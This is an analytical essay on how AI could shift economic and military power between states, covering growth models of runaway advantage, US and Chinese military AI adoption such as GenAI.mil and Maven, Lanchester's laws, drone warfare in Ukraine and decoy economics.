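Suppose A and B have economies of the same size, and AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year in each, but a year earlier in A. If B stands still during that year, A ends it 1.3 times as large. From then on both economies grow by 30 per cent a year, so A stays 1.3 times as large. If both started at 100, the absolute gap grows from 30 after the first year to about 414 ten years later, but by then B can also afford far more defence than before.

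If country A's economy grows at 30 per cent a year and country B's at 10 per cent, the ratio of A's output to B's is multiplied by 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.18, every year, so it doubles about every four years. If the two economies start out equal, A's is about 28 times as large after 20 years. If B then spent 5 per cent of its output on its armed forces, A could match that budget with less than 0.2 per cent of its own output.

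Growth might also speed up as an economy gets larger. Suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so that an economy of size 100 grows at 10 per cent a year and one of size 130 at 13 per cent. The table compares the three cases, each starting with A at 1.3 times B's size.

| Years later | Both grow at 30 per cent | A grows at 30 per cent, B at 10 | Growth rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
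| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 7.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 13 |

The last column comes from the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size, t is the time in years and k is a constant set to 0.001. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size. A's output would become infinite after 7.7 years, so no real economy could follow this path to the end.

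On this path, B always reaches a given size 2.3 years after A, so A's lead in time never grows. The gap in size still explodes because each economy grows by more and more in 2.3 years. If growth accelerates in this way, a head start alone is enough to widen the gap.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses the same equation to ask whether the leader in AI could come to dominate economically without attacking anyone. At present a country can invest its output in more machines but can't manufacture more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could manufacture workers too, and the extra output they produced would go into building still more. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

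Growth would have to become very fast for the leader to end up with nearly everything. An economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 per cent a year. If both later speed up to doubling every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

Trade among other countries is the first obstacle to a lasting American lead. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. The Forethought essay suggests two ways to reach that share. The first is for the United States to raise its share alone. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold around the industrial revolution, and if the ratio of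 American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 70 per cent. The second is for the United States and its allies to act together, since they already produce more than half.

One country would struggle to reach half of world output. Britain's share rose only from about 1 per cent to 8 per cent over some four centuries. An allied majority would be thin, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce only about 50.5 per cent of world output. The plan could therefore fail if even a small ally preferred to trade with everyone.

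Davidson is less worried about the fact that no country is self-sufficient. The United States, for example, can't make advanced chips without foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. He supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of the world economy would then keep the same share. The leader could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually. But his example of a sudden end to trade assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output, and a leader that relied on foreign chip machinery might well lose more than its rivals.

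He finds technological diffusion much harder to answer. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. The Forethought essay points out that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance rising with computing power, made similar systems easier to build. Buyers can take robots apart, and American companies would want to sell to the whole world. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to end up telling, say, German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany.

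Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort by the government, against the interests of the country's own companies. Davidson thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power might also try.

This is the weakest point in the argument, because the equation makes each country's growth depend only on its own size and so leaves out copying. One reply is that copying would be too slow to matter. If A's AI made research a hundred times faster, B's engineers would still need months to reverse-engineer a product, and by then it would be obsolete. That is persuasive if B has only human engineers, but AI nearly as good as A's would speed up B's copying too, and the closest follower is currently only months behind.

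Another calculation in the Forethought essay concerns a company with $1 trillion of machines and a nine-month lead in AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of physical capital, the company would have to double its machines every month, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the company would have more powerful AI by then than he had assumed, which makes faster doubling more plausible, but he still thinks it is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world.

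If a country did outgrow the others, it could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy would keep that share even after others caught up in technology. This would only preserve an existing dominance, unless arriving first let the country take more than its share of world output.

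### Sytsma's model of lasting economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2026) models a leader and a follower whose AI can do any work that people can, and his model includes copying. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as one in which the leader's gains produce further gains and the gap keeps widening, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. He doesn't claim that this would let the leader coerce anyone.

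The model tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology (x), in how widely its economy uses AI (z) and in computing hardware (h), all measured in logarithms. Once the initial head start has faded, these advantages change each year as follows:

- Technology: λₓx + βz
- Use of AI: λ_z z + ρx, minus a penalty when use outruns hardware
- Hardware: λ_h h + μy, where y is the leader's advantage in income

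Each λ (lambda) describes how an advantage changes by itself. It is negative if the advantage fades as the follower copies and catches up, and positive if the advantage grows. The other letters describe how the advantages affect one another. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and extra income pays for more hardware (μ). When hardware is scarce, the leader's technology improves only through the AI it can run.

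A lead can grow even if technology leaks steadily to the follower. When hardware is plentiful, the lead fades only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓ × λ_z is greater than β × ρ. For example, if λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1 (product 0.01), but grows if they are both 0.3 (product 0.09). Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can protect the lead, because a richer country can build more data centres than its rival.

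Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap was self-widening in about 79 per cent of runs, and in about 51 per cent the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. A "decisive" lead can also be quite modest, since in the self-widening runs that stayed below a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

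The model's weakest premise is the range for λₓ, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely, so about 62.5 per cent of draws are positive. A positive λₓ represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI. It makes the gap widen whatever the other values are. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ.

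About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λₓ probably reached a hundredfold gap (1,942 of roughly 2,500), compared with only about 5 per cent of the runs without one (82 of roughly 1,500). The overall figure of 51 per cent therefore depends mostly on how many runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Sytsma says that his results are not forecasts, and the 5 per cent figure is more relevant to readers who doubt that AI research will accelerate itself.

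The top of the range is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would speed up software progress three- to sixfold, and uses a fourfold speed-up. He assumes, for simplicity, that half of software progress matters and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain. This gives the leader about 0.5 of extra progress a year on the logarithmic scale. The model multiplies this 0.5 by the size of the lead, so the leader's extra progress keeps increasing, and a 10 per cent lead in technology becomes more than a millionfold lead after ten years. If the extra progress stayed at 0.5 a year, the lead would be about 160-fold. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but would eventually stop widening.

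He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy, which restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its building of new hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in about 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion but only about 12 per cent of cases with one. At full strength, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in only 19 per cent and under 1 per cent of these cases, respectively. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, but the strongest policy still prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved an intelligence explosion.

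These results assume that the follower can cut off the leader's chip supply. Today, however, the leader, the United States, restricts chip exports to China. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would probably find it very hard to restrict the leader's supply.

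## How the United States and China turn AI into military power

A rich state with excellent AI companies still needs soldiers who can use what those companies make. *Adoption* is the step from owning a technology to using it to fight differently. Pruet and colleagues report that Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone served a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

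People can use AI every day without adopting it in this sense. A staff officer who has a chatbot write the usual weekly report saves an afternoon. If headquarters abolishes the report because commanders can see the same data live, and so they move troops a day sooner, the army is fighting differently. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a similar standard in the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that an "AI-first" force has to redesign its procedures as if today's AI had existed when people first devised them.

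### The American offset strategies

American planners have long used better technology to counter opponents with larger forces, an approach they call an offset strategy. Scharre (2026), an analyst at CNAS, recounts its history in *Losing the War of the Future*, published in Foreign Affairs. In the first offset, early in the Cold War, the United States relied on nuclear weapons to balance the larger Soviet army in Europe. From the 1970s, the second offset used advances in chips, computer networks and satellites to produce stealth aircraft, precision-guided weapons and GPS. American forces used these to dismantle Iraq's military in 1991, and in 2003 they took Baghdad in three weeks.

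The Pentagon launched the third offset strategy in 2014, hoping that robotics and AI would counter Chinese and Russian numbers as precision weapons had countered Iraq's. But much of the new AI came from companies that wanted to sell it worldwide, so American forces couldn't expect to be the only ones who had it. The strategy therefore depended on their using it sooner or better than others.

### The strategies of January and August 2026

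Hegseth's January memo is based on the belief that military AI is a race won by speed. He set up seven projects, including one to invent ways of fighting with and against AI, one to build AI agents that help manage battles, and one to turn intelligence about enemy weapons into new American weapons within hours. Each project's intended users were to give a first demonstration within six months. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive rules that aren't set by law, and officials who refuse a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Commanders who run exercises without AI may have their funding reviewed. Hegseth accepted the risk of "imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend) because he considered moving too slowly a greater risk.

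He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. This would speed up only part of adoption, because retraining a brigade takes much longer than installing a model. But security approval for new software can take up to 18 months, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. If Chinese laboratories matched an American model after seven months and a Chinese unit could use their version immediately, it would have that version 11 months before an American unit waiting 18 months for approval could use the original.

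Other documents give AI a smaller role. Two weeks after the memo, the same department published its National Defense Strategy, which covers American defence as a whole. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told DefenseScoop (2026) that it mentions AI once, in connection with factories.

In August, the White House released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), whose main battlefield priorities are undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) notes that the White House wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI. The AI goal is much more modest than the "Military AI Dominance" of Hegseth's memo, though this may simply reflect how fast the field moves. The White House put AGI in a separate group of technologies whose timing and effects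 on security are uncertain.

The August strategy also calls for large numbers of cheap weapons alongside a few sophisticated ones. According to Payload, the strategy warns against competing in ways that rivals can cheaply counter.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give its three million staff access to commercial AI models, first Google's Gemini and later xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the launch. By the time he spoke, 1.7 million staff (57 per cent) had tried the platform and about half a million (17 per cent) used it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

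The Pentagon's AI platform has spread unusually quickly for a large bureaucracy, but the published figures on its use conflict. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June, three times the number of near-daily users that Mazol gave in September. According to MeriTalk, Stanley said the day after Mazol spoke that up to 2 million people used the platform each week. Mazol had given a lower figure for the total number of people who had ever used it.

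Most of the work is office work. The department recommends ChatGPT for documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked it for memos, slides and award nominations, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier". Better paperwork matters in an organisation of this size, but it is still far from changing how anyone fights.

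Stanley told the September conference that neither the Pentagon nor the industry has enough computing power to put AI into everything, and that the Pentagon should choose models no larger than each job needs.

### Replicator and the shortage of drones

Drones are harder to field than chatbots because they have to be manufactured. The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, but according to Scharre it produced only hundreds. The Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027. The US Army is acquiring 50,000 and wants at least a million by 2028. Ukraine makes four million a year, and at that rate would build the Pentagon's 340,000 in about a month.

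Small drones need no special technology, so better American research wouldn't close this gap. The Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby market from which small military drones developed. The Pentagon doesn't want to depend on its main rival, so it buys much more expensive American drones, many of which still contain Chinese parts. American arms companies are also accustomed to building small numbers of very advanced weapons.

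Scharre thinks the United States should be able to come close to Ukraine's drone output, because its economy is 140 times as large. He notes that when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. But Ukraine's total may be the wrong target. Ukraine uses up huge numbers of short-range drones along a land front, and most of them couldn't cross the Taiwan Strait. American factories' ability to raise production quickly in a war matters more, and it is still unproven.

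### Maven

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of AI changing how American forces work. It began in 2017 as software for labelling drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Maven now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence, marks possible targets and suggests which weapon to use against each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which brings stable long-term funding (Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026)).

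Maven's reputation is based on a few striking numbers, most of which come from people who run or promote it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) attributes the figure for the Iran war to defence officials.

| Claim | Where it comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people do the work of a 2,000-person targeting cell | The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with the 2003 invasion of Iraq | How much of the saving is due to AI |
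| 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then oversaw Maven, at a Palantir conference | How many were correct |
| Work that once took hours now fits into a short demonstration | Cameron Stanley, at a Palantir event | How it performs when an enemy interferes |
| More than 2,000 targets bombed in Iran in 96 hours | Defense Department officials | How many they would have hit without it |

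The staffing figure comes from research by Emelia Probasco at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It implies a hundredfold reduction in staff, but AI accounts for only part of that. Some of it comes from two decades of ordinary progress in computers, networks and software. The small team using Maven also had an easier job than the 2003 cell, because it worked in an exercise rather than a war.

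The figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour is harder to interpret, because it would come to 24,000 a day, while the United States and Israel struck only a little over 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Suppose state A can find 50 targets an hour but has enough aircraft and missiles to attack only 40. Software that finds 1,000 an hour would not increase the number of strikes. It would help only if it let A pick better targets or reach them before they move.

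American forces seem to have gained something like this. They often redirected aircraft to new targets mid-flight over Iran, and Scharre reports that they used AI to rank the targets and plan the strikes. That fits the definition of adoption much better than a count of recommendations does.

Maven has also spread well beyond targeting. Tom's Hardware reports that it had more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports more than 100,000 by September. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older computer systems and now handles data on logistics, readiness and budgets. The Marine Corps now files situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. Since October, any Marine command has been able to use the system. Before that, only selected units could use it, and only on a secret network.

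### The dispute with Anthropic

Maven used Anthropic's model Claude, which exposed the Pentagon to a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use it. In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days and to avoid models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Anthropic wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk".

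The Pentagon can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. A commander also can't base plans on software that its maker might forbid him to use. Anthropic can answer that no company has to sell a product for purposes it considers dangerous, and that Anthropic's own engineers know better than most people where its product fails.

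Whoever is right, the dispute hurt the military. It put at risk the Pentagon's access to one of the few companies that build frontier models, while forces at war were using that company's model. Over 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands, and in April more than 600 Google employees asked their company to stay out of all classified work. Scharre contrasts the Pentagon's behaviour in this dispute with its response after Google left Maven in 2018, when the Pentagon courted the industry and wrote ethical principles for military AI.

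Anthropic and the Pentagon were still at odds in August, when Breaking Defense named the company as the exception to Hegseth's enthusiasm for AI. The models on GenAI.mil in September came from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one drops out, but it would help less if engineers across the industry refused military work.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern war into three stages. In mechanised war, armies fight with engines and armour. In "informationized" war, they link their forces through sensors and networks. In "intelligentized" war, a literal translation of *zhinenghua*, AI helps commanders make decisions and lets machines act with less human control. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". The Communist Party has since told China's armed forces, the People's Liberation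 Army (PLA), to speed up all three kinds of modernisation together, with 2027 as the first milestone.

PLA theorists think of a modern military as a system, which an attacker can paralyse by breaking the links between its parts instead of destroying every ship and tank. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the PLA had begun to discuss "multi-domain precision warfare", in which Chinese commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find the weak points in an American force, then strike them from several directions at once. American commanders use Maven in quite a similar way. The PLA has a more elaborate theory of AI in war than the United States, but only the United States has used such a system in a large campaign.

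*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work and passing military research back to industry. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and the government applied it to AI in its 2017 plan for the field. China shares the Pentagon's problem that most of the best AI engineers work for companies. A Chinese company has much less freedom than Anthropic to refuse its government in public, but the PLA can't necessarily take whatever technology it wants and make it work.

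### What Chinese contracts and military writers reveal

The PLA publishes many of its unclassified contracts. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET found 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and software for maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition.

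Cole McFaul and colleagues later studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and established research institutes were still among the biggest winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were less traditional suppliers that declared no state ownership. China's military-civil fusion is therefore happening in practice, and it resembles an ordinary market more than some American accounts suggest.

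A contract shows only what the PLA wanted, however, and the most secret work doesn't appear in public notices. Reports of what the systems can do come mainly from their developers. For example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a planning system based on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Like the early claims about Maven, this claim is about speed and doesn't address the quality of the plans.

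Chinese experts are often less confident than Chinese developers. Sam Bresnick, also at CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI in 2024 and found experts worried about a shortage of good military data, sensors and networks that might fail in war, and weak testing and standards. The data shortage is especially hard to fix because China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Hegseth's memo lists two decades of data from American operations among the advantages that no other military can reproduce. But much of that data comes from fighting insurgents and would be of limited use in a naval war with China.

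The PLA's press has also complained for about a decade of the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. AI might help such officers by offering ready-made options, but an officer who can't judge a situation will also struggle to notice when the software's assessment is wrong.

Command structure may be another obstacle. Scharre expects drone swarms to require less hierarchical command. That would be awkward for the PLA, where political officers share authority with commanders to keep the party in control. An authoritarian state therefore may not adopt AI faster, even if its leaders can more easily overrule a reluctant air force.

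### Can the United States keep a lasting technological edge?

Scharre argues that the United States has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies and won't be able to gain one. Anyone can buy or build cheap drones. Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones, partly because of distillation, and companies sell their AI around the world. New models appear faster than any military can adopt them. The military advantage therefore goes to whichever military best uses the technology that is available to all.

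He finds support in Biddle's work on land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. If so, the large American lead of 1991 was unusual, and wars are normally fought between similarly equipped forces.

The argument is strong on drones but weaker on AI. Scharre calls the present position "essentially technological parity", which is too strong when most estimates put the gap at four to nine months. He also says that computing power determines how much AI a country can use, and that the United States and its partners control important parts of the chip supply. A country that can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model has a technological edge. Whether the United States can use its advantage in computing power depends on policy and on the Pentagon. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to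 China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, although none had arrived by April. Most American computing power belongs to companies, and Stanley says his department is short of it.

Scharre's conclusion also covers only part of military technology. Submarines and stealth aircraft remain difficult to copy, and clear superiority under the sea is still a goal of the August strategy. Iran destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million, which shows that a weaker state can do serious damage but doesn't rule out a lasting American technological advantage over China.

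He thinks the United States can extend its lead in AI from about three months to 18 months by restricting chips, distillation and the release of the most dangerous models. American forces would gain just as much time by fielding each new model 15 months sooner, which wouldn't require stopping China from doing anything.

Scharre is probably right that better AI models alone won't give the United States a lasting advantage. An advantage in adoption might last longer, but nobody yet has good evidence of which country is ahead.

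### What counts as evidence of adoption

Spending is a poor measure because governments count different things. The American defence budget for 2026 included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, about 1.3 per cent of the total. Of this, $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft and only $1.2 billion for supporting software. We would learn very little from comparing the $13.4 billion with CSET's estimate of $1.6 billion for the PLA in 2020, since that estimate covers an earlier year and came from a sample of public contracts.

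User counts measure access, and they become less reliable when funding depends on them. Hegseth ordered officials to base future funding mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Usage is much easier to measure than impact, so managers have a reason to encourage people to log in whether or not AI helps them. Scharre also wants the Pentagon to track monthly users and computing power, along with detailed studies of whether AI has made work faster, cheaper or more accurate. Those studies would be more informative than counts of users or computing power.

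His example of how the American services used drones in Iraq and Afghanistan shows why counting equipment and operators isn't enough. The Air Force kept its operators at bases in the United States, where they could fly missions continuously. The Army thought soldiers should deploy to the war, so about two-thirds of its operators were at home between deployments and not flying. With the same aircraft and 300 operators each, the Army would have had about 100 available to fly at any time and the Air Force far more. But the Army was ahead in accepting automated take-off and landing, which the Air Force resisted.

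A good test of Maven would have two similar headquarters plan the same battle, one with the system and one without it. Umpires would count the real targets each headquarters found, the civilians it mistook for soldiers and the losses it suffered. Both headquarters would then repeat the exercise with the network jammed and false data in the system. Changes that are hard to reverse are also good evidence, such as a headquarters permanently cutting its staff or an air force promoting officers for commanding drones.

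Combat is the most demanding test of military AI, but the conditions are rarely controlled. The Iran war showed that American forces could rely on AI during a large air campaign against an enemy that couldn't challenge them in the air. The PLA has no comparable combat record, so foreign governments have to judge its progress from exercises, contracts and the complaints of its own officers.

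## How the choice of applications changes who gains

The same AI model can steer a cheap drone, sort radar returns, advise a general or search software for flaws. Having a better model gives a large advantage in some of these uses and very little in others, so the leading developer's gain depends on which applications it builds.

In a RAND report, Burdette and colleagues divide the question into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyberattack against cyber defence. They call their assessment preliminary because researchers are only beginning to work out how AI changes fighting. They also advise the US military not to count on an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage" and to plan for rivals that adapt.

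### Quantity against quality

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very good, very expensive aircraft. AI makes large numbers of cheaper ones more attractive, because a robotic aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or trained pilot. An air force can also store it for years like a missile, with occasional tests, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, which summarises the RAND report. China's crewed J-20 would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie.

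Burdette and colleagues conclude that quantity could gain a significant edge over quality, though only for some applications. Another RAND study, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), suggests that drones cheap enough to lose could even let the United States defeat a major power whose forces are larger.

The RAND report's historical example is the German Me 262 of 1945, the first jet fighter in service. It was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, yet the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to cancel that advantage. The RAND researchers suspect that nine to one is about the largest edge in quality anyone can have over a sophisticated rival. A single aircraft is weak evidence for such a limit, and a believer in AI could reply that a much smarter aircraft would exceed it. The claim that three times as many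 aircraft can cancel a ninefold advantage is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on how the two sides fight.

### Lanchester's square and linear laws

The three-to-one figure comes from equations that the Russian M. Osipov and the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out independently in 1915 and 1916. The equations describe two forces that wear each other down.

Suppose state A has 100 aircraft and state B has 400, and each of A's aircraft destroys enemy aircraft nine times as fast as one of B's. Let a and b be the numbers of A's and B's aircraft still flying, and let k be the rate at which one of B's aircraft destroys A's.

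If every aircraft can see and shoot at any enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

- A loses k × b aircraft an hour.
- B loses 9k × a aircraft an hour.

Under Lanchester's *square law*, A wins if 9a² is larger than b² at the start, and B wins if b² is larger. The square of a number shrinks at twice the number times the rate at which the number itself falls. So 9a² shrinks at 9 × 2a × kb = 18kab, and b² shrinks at 2b × 9ka = 18kab. These rates are equal, so b² − 9a² stays the same throughout the battle. It starts at 160,000 − 90,000 = 70,000, so when A has lost its last aircraft, b² is 70,000 and B wins with about 265 aircraft left.

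A eventually loses all 100 of its aircraft and B loses only 135, because each loss takes away a larger share of A's firepower than of B's. At first, though, A would seem to be winning, since B loses 2.25 aircraft for each one A loses.

Under the *linear law*, a side's losses also depend on its own numbers, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. A loses kab aircraft an hour and B loses 9kab, so B loses nine aircraft for each one A loses throughout the battle. A can destroy all 400 of B's aircraft while losing about 44, and wins with about 56 left.

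The square law fits aimed fire in the open, where finding a target takes no time and a large force can concentrate on a small one. The linear law fits forces that fire into an area without seeing what is there, or that meet the enemy one at a time. It also fits fights where finding a target takes much longer than shooting it, since a searcher finds targets more often when the enemy force is larger.

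Even when fire is aimed, B has to get all 400 aircraft into the battle together. If they arrive in two groups of 200, A wins under the square law: 9a² falls from 90,000 to 50,000 and then to 10,000, which leaves A with 33 aircraft. Longer range also helps A. If each of its aircraft shoots down one of B's before B can fire, B has 300 left and the two sides are exactly matched.

Real battles usually fall between the two laws, and analysts sometimes replace the square law's exponent of 2 with 1.5. The table applies each version to the battle above and then to the price of the robotic fighter, assuming the crewed J-20 is nine times as effective.

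| Exponent | A's 100 against B's 400 | Robots needed to match one crewed fighter | Cost of those robots, if the fighter costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | B wins with 265 left | 3 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | A wins with 23 left | 4.3 | 0.92 |
| 1 (linear law) | A wins with 56 left | 9 | 1.9 |

The robots cost less than the crewed fighter under the square law but nearly twice as much under the linear law. ScienceBlog's claim that a force of 950 cheap drones beats 300 superb ones "every time" is true only if the square law holds.

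The price could also change. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes autonomous aircraft as a potentially cheaper alternative to crewed fighters but warns about early cost goals. If the robot cost twice as much as RAND estimates, three of them would cost about 1.3 times as much as the J-20, and the larger number would no longer be cheaper even under the square law. The case for quantity is therefore good but conditional, and strongest for machines that stay simple.

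### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on cheap drones, but it isn't a clean test of Lanchester's laws. Lanchester described forces that keep shooting until the enemy destroys them, whereas a one-way attack drone destroys itself when it hits. If a fixed share of drones get through, doubling their number doubles the damage rather than quadrupling it.

For such drones, better software and more production can substitute for each other. If jamming is so effective that only 10 per cent of an army's drones hit their targets, software that raises the figure to 40 per cent increases the number of hits as much as quadrupling production would.

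Jamming matters because most of the drones on both sides have had human pilots. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk given after he visited Ukraine, Scharre explained that such a drone depends completely on its communications link. If a jammer drowns out the radio signal, the pilot loses control.

Terminal guidance is the defense against jamming that uses AI. The pilot chooses a target, and if jamming then cuts the link, software on the drone steers it the rest of the way. The software is a small program that can follow a vehicle in a video image, so a country doesn't need a frontier model to build it.

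Fibre-optic control solves the same problem without AI. A thin cable unwinds behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the video, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Both armies also hang nets over roads and positions, and these catch drones whether a person or a program is steering.

These advantages lasted for different lengths of time. Turkish TB-2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but Russian air defences had largely driven them from the front within months. People considered them cheap before the war, but the blogger Vernon now counts them as scrap in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*. Russian units were flying fibre-optic drones in large numbers in 2024. The cable still defeats jammers, but Ukraine was making its own fibre-optic drones within about a year.

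Ukraine's experience supports RAND's view that quantity is becoming more important, at least for short-range weapons on a land front. It is much less encouraging for a forerunner, because a state with middling AI and good workshops could have made nearly all of these improvements, and the most reliable way to counter jamming was to control drones by cable. According to a report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the weapons a country can produce before a war ends matter as much as those it had at the start. That seems right for drones, which armies use up by the million and have to keep redesigning.

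### Hiding against finding

Armies have more satellites, radars and drones than analysts can watch. AI can combine their data quickly, which helps the side that is searching. Burdette and colleagues expect searching to become more effective, but they think the side that is hiding can still compete, partly by using AI to organise deception.

Edward Geist, one of the RAND researchers, had proposed "fog of war machines" with a co-author in War on the Rocks in 2019. These are automated planners that make an enemy's information worse. According to ScienceBlog, such a system could direct swarms of decoys, produce false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces to add to the confusion.

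AI that detects fakes may not help the searcher much. A detector has to learn from genuine examples, and according to the War on the Rocks article, armies are likely to spoil those too by putting signs of fakery into their real radio traffic. Enemy software trained on this traffic would learn the wrong differences between real and false signals.

Better software can make simple decoys much less effective. In one example, B has 20 missile launchers and 80 decoys, and A has 40 missiles that never miss. If A can't tell the launchers from the decoys, it destroys about eight launchers. With software that recognises 18 of the 20 launchers and mistakes only 10 per cent of the decoys for launchers, A picks out 26 targets and hits them all, destroying 18 launchers.

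B can respond by building 800 decoys. The same software then picks out 98 targets, but A has missiles for only 40, so B loses about seven launchers. A could restore its advantage by cutting the software's error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but B could then build ten times as many decoys or make them more convincing. The side that can take the next step more cheaply wins, and that is probably B if a decoy is a painted balloon with a heater inside.

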